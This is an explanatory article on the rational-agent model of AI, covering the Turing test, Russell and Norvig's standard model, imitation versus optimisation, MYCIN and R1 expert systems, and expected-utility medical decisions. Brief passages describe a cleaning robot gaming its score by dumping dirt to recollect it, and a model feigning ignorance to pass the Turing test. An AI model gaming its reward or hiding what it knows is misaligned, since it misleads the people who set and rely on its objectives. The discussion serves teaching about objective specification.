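# The rational-agent model of AI and the difficulty of specifying objectives

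## Human likeness and rational action as two standards for machine intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and building of machines that perform tasks for which people use intelligence, such as holding a conversation, diagnosing an illness or driving a car. The field got its name in 1956, and its researchers have never agreed on a single definition of success, but two standards have guided most of their work. Under the first, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it does what a skilled human would do. Under the second, which computer scientists call the rational-agent model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve a stated objective, whether or not any human would have chosen them. The rational-agent model underlies much of the field's mathematics, but it requires the designer to state the objective, which is difficult.

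Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* first appeared in 1995, divide conceptions of machine intelligence into four approaches, based on two distinctions. The first is whether a conception concerns thought or behaviour. The second is whether it compares machines with people or with an ideal of correctness, which Russell and Norvig call rationality.

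| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: reproduce the steps of human reasoning | Thinking rationally: draw only correct inferences |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: behave as a person would | Acting rationally: choose the actions expected to achieve the objective best |

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the thinking-humanly approach with the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. They cared less about whether it reached correct answers than about whether its reasoning steps matched those of human subjects on the same problems. The thinking-rationally approach goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms and developed through formal logic. By 1965 programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation, but this kind of logic requires knowledge that is certain, which is rare outside mathematics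 and games. Sensible action also involves more than correct inference. A person who touches a hot stove does better to pull away at once than to deduce first that they should.

### The Turing test

A famous test of whether a machine acts humanly comes from Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he found the question of whether machines can think too ill-defined to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to prevent one. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, one person and one machine both claim to be the human. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the 70 per cent figure that people often cite as Turing's pass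 mark comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

Language models have begun to pass the Turing test, but the evidence is not settled. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had students and paid online participants hold simultaneous five-minute conversations with a person and a program, then pick out the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and in 36 per cent without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that judges could spot a weak opponent, in 23 per cent. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a 15-minute replication in which models still passed, by a narrower margin, and another three-player experiment with a contrasting result.

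The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts tended to be most accurate when based on clues such as a witness not knowing something that any AI should know, so a well-informed model has to appear to know less than it does to win. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. That ability is real and could be used for fraud, but penalising a machine for knowing too much is an odd standard for most engineering. Russell and Norvig note that AI researchers put little effort into passing the test, and they compare the field to aeronautics, which made progress once its inventors stopped copying birds.

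### Agents, policies and performance measures

The standard of rational action requires a definition of an agent. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A person is an agent by this definition, and Russell and Norvig concede that a clock is too. The term does not imply acting on someone's behalf. A later edition's version of the chapter gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

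A policy is a rule that specifies the robot's action for every possible history of observations. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In principle, a programmer could write out any policy as a table with one row per history. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, so in practice people look for a compact program that produces the same actions.

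A performance measure is the standard for judging a policy by the robot's effect on its surroundings. The standard must come from outside the robot, because an agent that scored itself could achieve perfection by deluding itself. Suppose the measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and that clean squares stay clean. Then no policy has a higher expected score than the simple one. If both squares start dirty and the robot starts on A, it cleans A at step 1, moves at step 2, cleans B at step 3 and finishes with 1,998 points, counting after each action. From step 4 onwards it moves back and forth between two clean squares, which does not lower its score.

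If the performance measure also deducts one point for every move, the same policy finishes with 1,000 points, while a robot that stops after step 3 finishes with 1,997. The first robot is no longer rational, although nothing about it has changed. Rationality in this sense depends on the performance measure, what the agent knows about its environment, the actions open to it and what it has observed so far.

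Rationality also depends on the expected result, meaning the average over possible results weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls on him from a passing airliner. He acted rationally because he had no reason to expect the accident. No designer could meet a definition that required the best action in hindsight.

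The robot's objective is whatever its maker built or trained it to achieve. Ideally the objective matches the performance measure, but this isn't guaranteed. The robot also need not represent either one, and its rule about sucking and moving makes no reference to points. Similarly, in Russell and Norvig's example, a calculator's square-root function performs well without explicitly representing the standard people use to judge it.

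### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of applying these ideas the standard model, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. This division of labour goes back at least to Aristotle, who remarked that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, never about whether to. Other fields use the same model. Control theorists design controllers that minimise a cost function, which for the vacuum cleaner might combine its distance from a planned path with the current its motors draw. Operations researchers look for a policy that maximises a sum of rewards, say one for each room finished before the battery runs out. Statisticians choose the decision rule with the smallest expected loss, where the loss might be the penalty for mistaking a shadow for dirt. Economists treat the customer who buys the robot as maximising utility, and sometimes a government as maximising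 a measure of social welfare. These fields use different terms for much the same mathematics, since minimising a cost *C* is the same problem as maximising −*C*.

The textbook helped teach this outlook to a generation of students. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, called it the first attempt to present the field's technical achievements to a broad scientific audience in terms of agents acting in real environments. She listed decision theory, control theory, economics and statistics among its sources. More than 1,500 universities use the fourth edition, according to Pearson's listing for *Artificial Intelligence*, but courses that use the book don't necessarily emphasise the agent theme. A course built on the book at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s gave the theme little lecture time, because search algorithms and much else made sense without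 it.

The fourth edition, of 2020, uses the name "standard model" and attaches a warning. Russell and Norvig call the model a useful guide since the field's beginnings and probably the wrong one for the long run, because it assumes that people can supply a complete and correct objective. (Russell's proposed replacement leaves the machine uncertain about what the objective is.)

### What the designer has to supply

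A designer who builds a cleaning robot by imitation records a good human cleaner in many homes, pairing what the cleaner saw with what the cleaner did next. The designer never has to explain what makes the cleaning good, but someone must already be able to do the job, and the robot has little to guide it in a room unlike any in the recordings. A designer who uses the rational-agent model instead writes down a criterion of success and uses search or learning to find behaviour that meets it. Nobody has to know how to clean well, but anything the designer leaves out of the criterion is given no weight in selecting the robot's behaviour.

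The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write π(*a* | *h*) for the probability that policy π takes action *a* after the history of observations *h*. A common form of imitation takes recorded pairs (*h*₁, *a*₁), …, (*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ) and looks for the policy that maximises

log π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) + … + log π(*a*ₙ | *h*ₙ).

This sum is largest when the policy reproduces the frequencies of the cleaner's own choices. Rational action starts instead from a performance measure *V* on sequences of states of the surroundings, and looks for the policy that maximises

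E[*V*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) | π],

the expected score of the states that the policy brings about. The human cleaner's choices appear in the first expression and are absent from the second.

For that reason, only the second expression can reward performance above the human level. Once a policy copies the cleaner perfectly, it can gain nothing more under the first expression, and an action better than the cleaner's counts as an error. Imitators can still outdo people in lesser ways. They do not get tired, and a policy that copies many people may average out their individual mistakes. But the imitation objective does not reward a method that none of those people would have used.

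The best-known illustration comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and on move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, a kind of approach to an opposing stone, on the fifth line. In recollections reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, says that players learn from an early age to make that move only on the third or fourth line, and that some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Move 37 was a blunder by the standard of resemblance to expert play but excellent by the standard of winning. A successor program, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself and rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which human players now study.

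Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules determine who won, and there are no such rules for judging what a machine does in a living room.

### Scoring actions and scoring outcomes

Imitation objectives score actions. The robot scores well if it does what the cleaner did, regardless of the floor's later condition. Rules of conduct, such as never entering the nursery or stopping when someone is in the way, also score actions. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, whatever actions produced them. If the owner lays a new carpet that the robot's brush tears, a score that counts damage to the carpet drops, but the imitation score for each brushstroke doesn't change.

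AI textbooks support the consequentialist position. *Agent Design Space*, part of an introduction to AI, holds that the only reason for choosing one action over another is that it leads to more desirable outcomes. Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure what they actually want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. For example, a robot that earns points for collecting dirt can earn more by dumping its load on the floor and collecting it again, which would gain it nothing if it earned points for clean floors instead.

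A designer who scores a robot on outcomes instead of actions has less idea what it will do, because the optimiser chooses the actions. The same freedom that allowed AlphaGo's move 37 could also let a robot take an unwelcome shortcut through the kitchen.

The distinction between scoring actions and scoring outcomes is not always clear. In the two-square world, the penalty of one point per move scores an action, so the amended performance measure already combined the two. Any score on actions can also become a score on outcomes if the record of what the robot did counts as part of the outcome. A practical test is whether the objective would rate the same act differently if its effects on the surroundings were different.

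### Two standards in the same machine

According to Russell, AI needed a notion of intelligence as soon as it emerged in the 1940s and 1950s. Some early researchers tried to emulate human cognition, but rationality became the prevailing notion. The rational agents of the first decades used logic and formed definite plans for definite goals. Probability and machine learning later changed the methods, but rationality remained the standard. This account differs from a history in which researchers first copied people and later learned to optimise, although Turing's game and expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program whose rules came from specialists, seem to fit the early part of that history.

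Russell is an interested party, having done as much as anyone to make the rational agent central to AI, and "won out" overstates the case, since cognitive modelling flourished in the same period. Individual systems also fit poorly into a story of successive eras. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it improve by playing against itself. Developers of today's large language models follow a similar order. Dharna and colleagues describe them as starting with supervised learning on vast amounts of internet data, much of it text that people wrote. They then teach the models skills such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

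## Expert systems and the attempt to copy specialists' judgement

An expert system is a program that reaches specialist conclusions by reasoning over knowledge obtained from human experts. Researchers developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and many companies took it up in the 1980s. MYCIN, a medical program, became the model for much of this work. In his foreword to a 1984 book by MYCIN's builders, Newell remarked that the program had all the features that became clichés of expert systems.

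A typical expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what the specialists know, mostly as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to a particular case. Keeping the two apart lets people add or correct a rule without reprogramming the rest. It also let MYCIN's builders remove its medical rules and use the remainder, which they called EMYCIN, for other problems in medicine and engineering.

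An inference engine can apply rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data, applies every rule whose conditions the data satisfy, adds the conclusions to the data and repeats. In backward chaining, it starts from a question, looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it, and treats the conditions of those rules as further questions. Forward chaining works well when all the data arrive at the start. Backward chaining is more useful when someone has to supply the data piece by piece, because the program asks only for facts relevant to the question.

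### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Rule 037, a typical example, applies to an organism whose identity is not yet certain. If the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, the rule assigns it to the family Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8.

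A consultation began with a single goal rule, which was roughly that if some organism requires treatment, MYCIN should list the drugs that may work and choose the best. To apply the rule, MYCIN had to find out whether any organism required treatment. Under another rule, organisms associated with significant disease did, so MYCIN next had to establish whether the organism was significant. Under a further rule, it probably was if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter it. A full consultation took 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind any of them.

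The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the conclusion is false) to +1 (the conclusion is true), with 0 meaning the evidence is absent or evenly balanced. The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. When a rule's conditions were uncertain, MYCIN took the lowest of their certainties and multiplied it by the rule's certainty factor. For example, if the organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and possibly aerobic (0.6), Rule 037 supports its conclusion with a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

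Several rules might support the same conclusion. If two of them give it positive certainties *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

If two rules support a conclusion with certainties of 0.8 and 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.2 below full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and positive evidence short of certainty never adds up to more than 1.

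MYCIN's builders arrived at some of this arithmetic by trial and error. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their book, they describe an early version that added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so one objection could cancel any amount of support. The builders changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same example now came out at about 0.99. (Critics also questioned whether certainty factors made sense as probabilities.)

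MYCIN's treatment recommendations did not depend much on the exact values of its rules' certainty factors. In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three, partly because a single antibiotic often works against many organisms.

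### Testing MYCIN against specialists

In two early studies of blood infections, specialists approved about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice. The builders had wanted 90 per cent approval before any clinical use, but they didn't know how highly the same specialists would have rated a human colleague. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

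In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems by hiding the source of the advice. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making nine human prescribers in all. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, then judged whether each prescription was equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The table counts the first two verdicts as acceptable.

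| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
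| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. It tied with the treatment actually given on the number of cases that most judges accepted, and it used fewer drugs. The treating doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. The study supports the claim that MYCIN could prescribe for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, at least from a written summary.

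Here, "as well as" was measured by experts' approval. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's builders say that they counted it as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They chose this standard partly because patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment and recover despite the wrong one, so results in individual cases are a poor guide. Checking whether the drugs covered the organism that the laboratory eventually found is more objective, but it doesn't penalise a doctor who prescribes every available drug. It also did little to distinguish the prescribers, since half of them never missed a treatable organism.

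The experts, however, often disagreed. A later analysis of the same data found that two judges chosen at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. In 53 of the 100 combinations of prescriber and case, neither side had a two-thirds majority. Neither differences in the judges' strictness nor a few odd cases explained the pattern. In 22 instances, a judge also gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, perhaps because the prescriptions differed in dose, which the judges had been told to ignore.

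In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, the patient had meningococcal meningitis. MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four judges prescribed penicillin together with a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's advice. More drugs cover more possible infections but carry more risk of side effects. Doctors who agree about what might be wrong with the patient can still weigh those risks differently, and the researchers did not tell the judges how to weigh them.

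A program evaluated by judges' approval can still outscore individual specialists. MYCIN did, and Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to its thoroughness, since it always checked for the rare diseases covered by its rules. But a treatment better than any the judges would accept would have counted as a failure. The objective of imitating specialists has the same limitation.

Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. Its builders retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, before the meningitis study was published. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors also couldn't enter an important fact before MYCIN prompted them for it. Most would rather have telephoned a colleague. The ratings didn't take these inconveniences into account.

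### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system had a task with clearer standards of success. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program to do this, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON. It used forward chaining because the order listed the parts at the start. It added anything missing, such as a cable, and drew diagrams showing where each component went.

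Digital began using R1 in 1980, when it had fewer than 1,000 rules. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. Estimates of Digital's annual savings range from $25 million to $40 million, the figure in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The savings are avoided costs, such as free replacement parts for customers whose orders were wrong, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Even so, R1 was in daily use for years, unlike most other expert systems of the period.

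R1's mistakes were also easier to discover than MYCIN's. If a cabinet had no room for a component, the technician assembling the computer would find out, whatever the specialists thought of the configuration. R1 usually needed only to find an arrangement of the parts that worked, not the best one, and it didn't have to weigh one kind of harm against another.

Keeping the rules up to date took a lot of work. Digital regularly introduced new products, and each could require new rules and changes to old ones. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. The program still performed well, but programmers found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital had to design a new rule language to keep it manageable.

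### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Knowledge engineers turn a specialist's knowledge into rules, and this work limited how quickly anyone could build an expert system. The Stanford group had already run into this difficulty with DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, they recall that when they began work on MYCIN, asking doctors to tell them everything they knew was useless. The doctors weren't used to analysing their own reasoning. They did better when the engineers asked about a particular difficult patient and then pressed them to justify each decision.

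*Knowledge Engineering* describes the cycle that followed. A doctor suggested a rule, and the engineer added it to the knowledge base and reran old cases to check that it hadn't broken anything. If it had, they discussed the problem and tried again. Otherwise the doctor tried new cases until the system got one wrong, and the cycle restarted. Better editing tools helped, but the builders' attempts to let doctors enter knowledge without an engineer largely failed.

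They had also hoped that doctors could write each rule without looking at the others. In a 1976 memo about whether to carry an umbrella, Clancey explained why this could fail. Suppose that a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain and a sky with many clouds each slightly support rain (0.1 each), and that summer counts strongly against it (−0.9). The formula of the time combined the three into −0.71, which meant leaving the umbrella at home. But Clancey thought clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when both are unusual, and he would have put the combined figure at +0.5. Each rule looked reasonable alone, but the formula went wrong whenever the summer rule applied with one or both of the others. A knowledge engineer can write a special rule for each such combination, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

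The work was even harder when specialists disagreed. The Stanford group had no method for reaching a consensus, and their best solution was to put one person, the knowledge base "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. A professor of infectious diseases at Stanford warned them that even if everyone there agreed on the certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably wouldn't.

Knowledge engineering starts with what specialists say about their reasoning, whereas imitation learning, as in the cleaning robot example, starts with records of what a person did. MYCIN's rules came from specialists' accounts, and no learning procedure fitted them to past prescriptions. Its builders list learning from examples and learning by watching as separate methods, and tried neither with MYCIN. An imitator might pick up habits that a specialist can't put into words, and so avoid part of the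 bottleneck. (Developers of language models now use imitation on a very large scale.) But a doctor could read Rule 037, dispute it and have it changed, which is much harder with a habit that a network has learned from thousands of cases.

### Brittleness outside the expected cases

Expert systems were brittle. They could perform well on the cases their builders had in mind and fail badly on cases just outside them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe systems like MYCIN as sharply focused on a single task, with rules that often don't specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. A doctor can usually recognise an unfamiliar problem and refer the patient to someone else, but an expert system with no rule for recognising such a problem just applies the rules it has.

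The computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, and MYCIN accepted the answer. Its builders had given it a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to stop it from asking silly questions. But they had not anticipated this entry, and MYCIN lacked the general knowledge of the body needed to work out that it was impossible.

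Part of the problem was that MYCIN's rules recorded what to conclude but not why. A rule could rest on a definition, a known cause, a statistical correlation or a doctor's experience, and the inference engine processed all four in the same way. The rule against giving tetracycline to young children, for example, did not state the harm it was meant to prevent. MYCIN therefore could not determine when the reason for a rule no longer applied, or when it also applied to a case the rule didn't mention.

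### Where the objective went

MYCIN's goal rule was to choose the best treatment, but it did not define "best". A definition would have had to specify how bad it is to miss a fatal infection, how bad it is to give a toxic drug to someone who doesn't need it, and how to weigh one against the other. The specialists made such trade-offs whenever they prescribed, and their judgements entered MYCIN through the certainty factors of individual rules.

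For example, one of MYCIN's rules for burned patients suggested treating for *Pseudomonas* but left out several other bacteria that can also infect burns. The specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered it, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Other rules raised its certainty factor further once there was already some evidence for it. The resulting number looked like a degree of belief that the bacterium was present, but it also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave the infection untreated. Someone reading a rule could not tell whether a certainty factor of 0.8 meant that an organism was very likely or only fairly likely but deadly.

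This mattered less while the specialists' priorities suited everyone who used the program. But suppose a hospital wanted to prescribe fewer antibiotics to slow the spread of resistant bacteria. MYCIN had no single setting for the balance between treating too much and too little. Someone would have had to go through the rules, ask the specialists how much of each number was likelihood and how much was caution, and then change the part that was caution.

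Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the builders on whether they were modelling how expert doctors think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program whose decisions were as good as the experts' and made sense to the experts. They later concluded that certainty factors were better understood as measuring how important it was to act on a conclusion than how probable it was. They wrote that they could in principle have kept probabilities separate from the costs and benefits of treatment, but that this would have taken more precision than the specialists were willing or able to supply.

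## Rational choice as maximising expected utility

In 1981 Allen Newell proposed that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. With this principle of rationality, an observer can predict an intelligent agent's behaviour from its goals and knowledge alone. If a woman has promised to meet a friend at a restaurant and knows where it is, the friend can expect her to turn up without any theory of how her brain works.

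"Selects" here means that the agent puts the action on a shortlist. If several actions lead to the goal, all of them stay on the list. If the agent has two goals, it keeps only the actions that achieve both. But suppose a doctor wants to cure an infection without damaging the patient's kidneys, and every effective drug can damage them. No action is sure to achieve both goals, so the shortlist is empty. The cure itself may also be uncertain. A drug that works in 90 per cent of patients may not cure this one, and the principle applies only when the agent knows that an action will lead to its goal. Because an agent either reaches a goal or doesn't, goals alone can't determine how much risk to the kidneys the doctor should accept for a better chance of a cure.

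Newell knew of these gaps and of the standard remedy, which is to give the agent numerical preferences and have it maximise their expected value. He thought this gave up on explaining actions by goals and knowledge, since a complete set of preferences over every possible situation already contains the agent's choices. This is a reasonable objection to the remedy as an explanation of behaviour, and it also shows how much the remedy requires a machine's designer to specify.

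### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how numerical preferences can come from simple comparisons. They considered lotteries, meaning options that produce each of several outcomes with a known probability. A drug is a lottery in this sense if it brings full recovery with probability 0.90, recovery with hearing loss with probability 0.08 and death with probability 0.02. Textbooks usually state their assumptions about a rational agent's preferences as four axioms:

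- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of ending up with C instead.

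The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up holding the option they started with. The argument for independence is that if C happens, the choice between A and B made no difference, and if C doesn't happen, the agent gets the option it prefers. (Philosophers and economists still dispute whether rationality requires all four axioms.)

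The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that produces outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the expected utility is

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

The drug example shows why this works. Give full recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between recovery and death that the patient finds exactly as good as living with hearing loss. Suppose it is a 95 per cent chance of recovery and a 5 per cent chance of death. Hearing loss then gets a utility of 0.95. By independence, the patient should not mind if that gamble replaces hearing loss wherever it occurs. After the replacement, the drug is just a gamble between recovery and death, with a chance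 of recovery of

0.90 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.976.

A second drug never affects hearing but kills 3 per cent of patients and cures the rest, so its chance of recovery is 0.97. The patient should take the first drug. Another patient, perhaps a violinist, might give hearing loss a utility of only 0.80. The first drug's expected utility would then be 0.964, so the second would be the better choice.

The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but place no limit on what it prefers. Both patients are therefore rational by this standard, as are a patient who would rather die than lose any hearing and a robot that consistently prefers dirty floors even though its owner wants clean ones. A designer who adopts the theorem as a standard for a machine must still choose the machine's utility function.

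Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of that person's choices, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The theorem therefore gives no basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's. Utility is also different from money. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) gives the example of a person who prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The two options have the same expected payment, but this person's utility for $500 is more than halfway from the utility of nothing to that of $1,000.

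Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, as in roulette, but a doctor rarely knows the probabilities of different outcomes. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover such cases. He started from preferences between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. From a longer list of axioms, he derived a utility function and a set of probabilities. The probabilities represent the agent's degrees of belief, which its choices between bets reveal. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads must consider rain more than 50 per cent likely.

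These probabilities, called subjective probabilities, can apply to events without a long run of similar cases. They change as evidence arrives, and two people who start with different beliefs will generally agree eventually if they see enough of the same data.

### When to treat a patient

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a serious disease. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patient gives the four possible results these utilities:

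| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat** | 65 | 95 |
| **Do not treat** | 20 | 100 |

The benefit of treating a sick patient, *B*, is 65 − 20 = 45. The harm of treating a healthy one, *C*, is 100 − 95 = 5. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment changes the patient's expected utility by

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Treatment is the better choice when this is positive, which happens when

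*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*).

For this patient the threshold is 5/50, or 0.1. If tests put the probability of disease at 0.3, the expected gain from treatment is 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points and the expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the doctor should treat.

A second patient has the same test results but dreads the side effects, and gives unnecessary treatment a utility of 70 instead of 95. *C* is now 30, and the threshold rises to 30/75, or 0.4. Treatment would gain 13.5 points and lose 21, so the doctor should wait. The advice has reversed although no medical fact has changed. (A patient who dreads side effects would probably also give a lower utility to being sick and treated. That would reduce *B* and raise the threshold further.)

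The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so measuring utility from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 would not change it. The threshold can be very low. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, suggest that antibiotics may be appropriate for a patient whose probability of having syphilis is only 0.001. By the formula, treating that patient is right if untreated syphilis is more than 999 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

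MYCIN's certainty factors often combined likelihood and the importance of treatment in one number. The threshold formula separates them, so a laboratory result changes *p*, while a patient's wishes change *B* and *C*. A doctor and patient can therefore argue about either the likelihood or the importance of treatment without reconsidering the other.

### The value judgement behind the tetracycline rule

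MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, supplied the reasoning that the rule left out. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. The last step is not a medical fact but a judgement that stained teeth are bad enough to rule out the drug. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain the rules they followed, or explained them slowly and tentatively. They didn't need to go through the intermediate steps each time, because those steps were usually the same for each patient.

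In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) analysed the tetracycline rule as a choice between uncertain outcomes. They set out the probabilities and utilities that would justify the rule, then used a computer tool to calculate and plot how the best choice depended on them.

Some invented figures show what such an analysis can reveal. Suppose that tetracycline would cure a child's infection with probability 0.95 and the best alternative with probability 0.90, and that tetracycline stains the teeth of one child in five. Let *H* be the harm of an uncured infection and *D* the harm of stained teeth. Tetracycline is the better drug if

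0.05*H* > 0.2*D*,

which means if leaving the infection uncured is more than four times as bad as staining the teeth. For a mild infection, the rule gives good advice. For one that is likely to kill the child, it gives terrible advice, and nothing in its wording would alert the user. If another drug works equally well, the left-hand side is zero and the rule is right however little anyone minds stained teeth.

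A rule like this is quick to apply and usually correct, so it is still useful alongside decision analysis. But a knowledge engineer can use the inequality to work out when the rule should have exceptions. The inequality also lets a parent who disagrees with the rule say whether they dispute the chance of staining or how much a stain matters.

### How people choose and how they should

Patrick Suppes asked MYCIN's builders whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) takes up the same distinction and credits it to Suppes. A descriptive theory of decisions is an account of how people choose, and a prescriptive or normative theory is an account of how they should.

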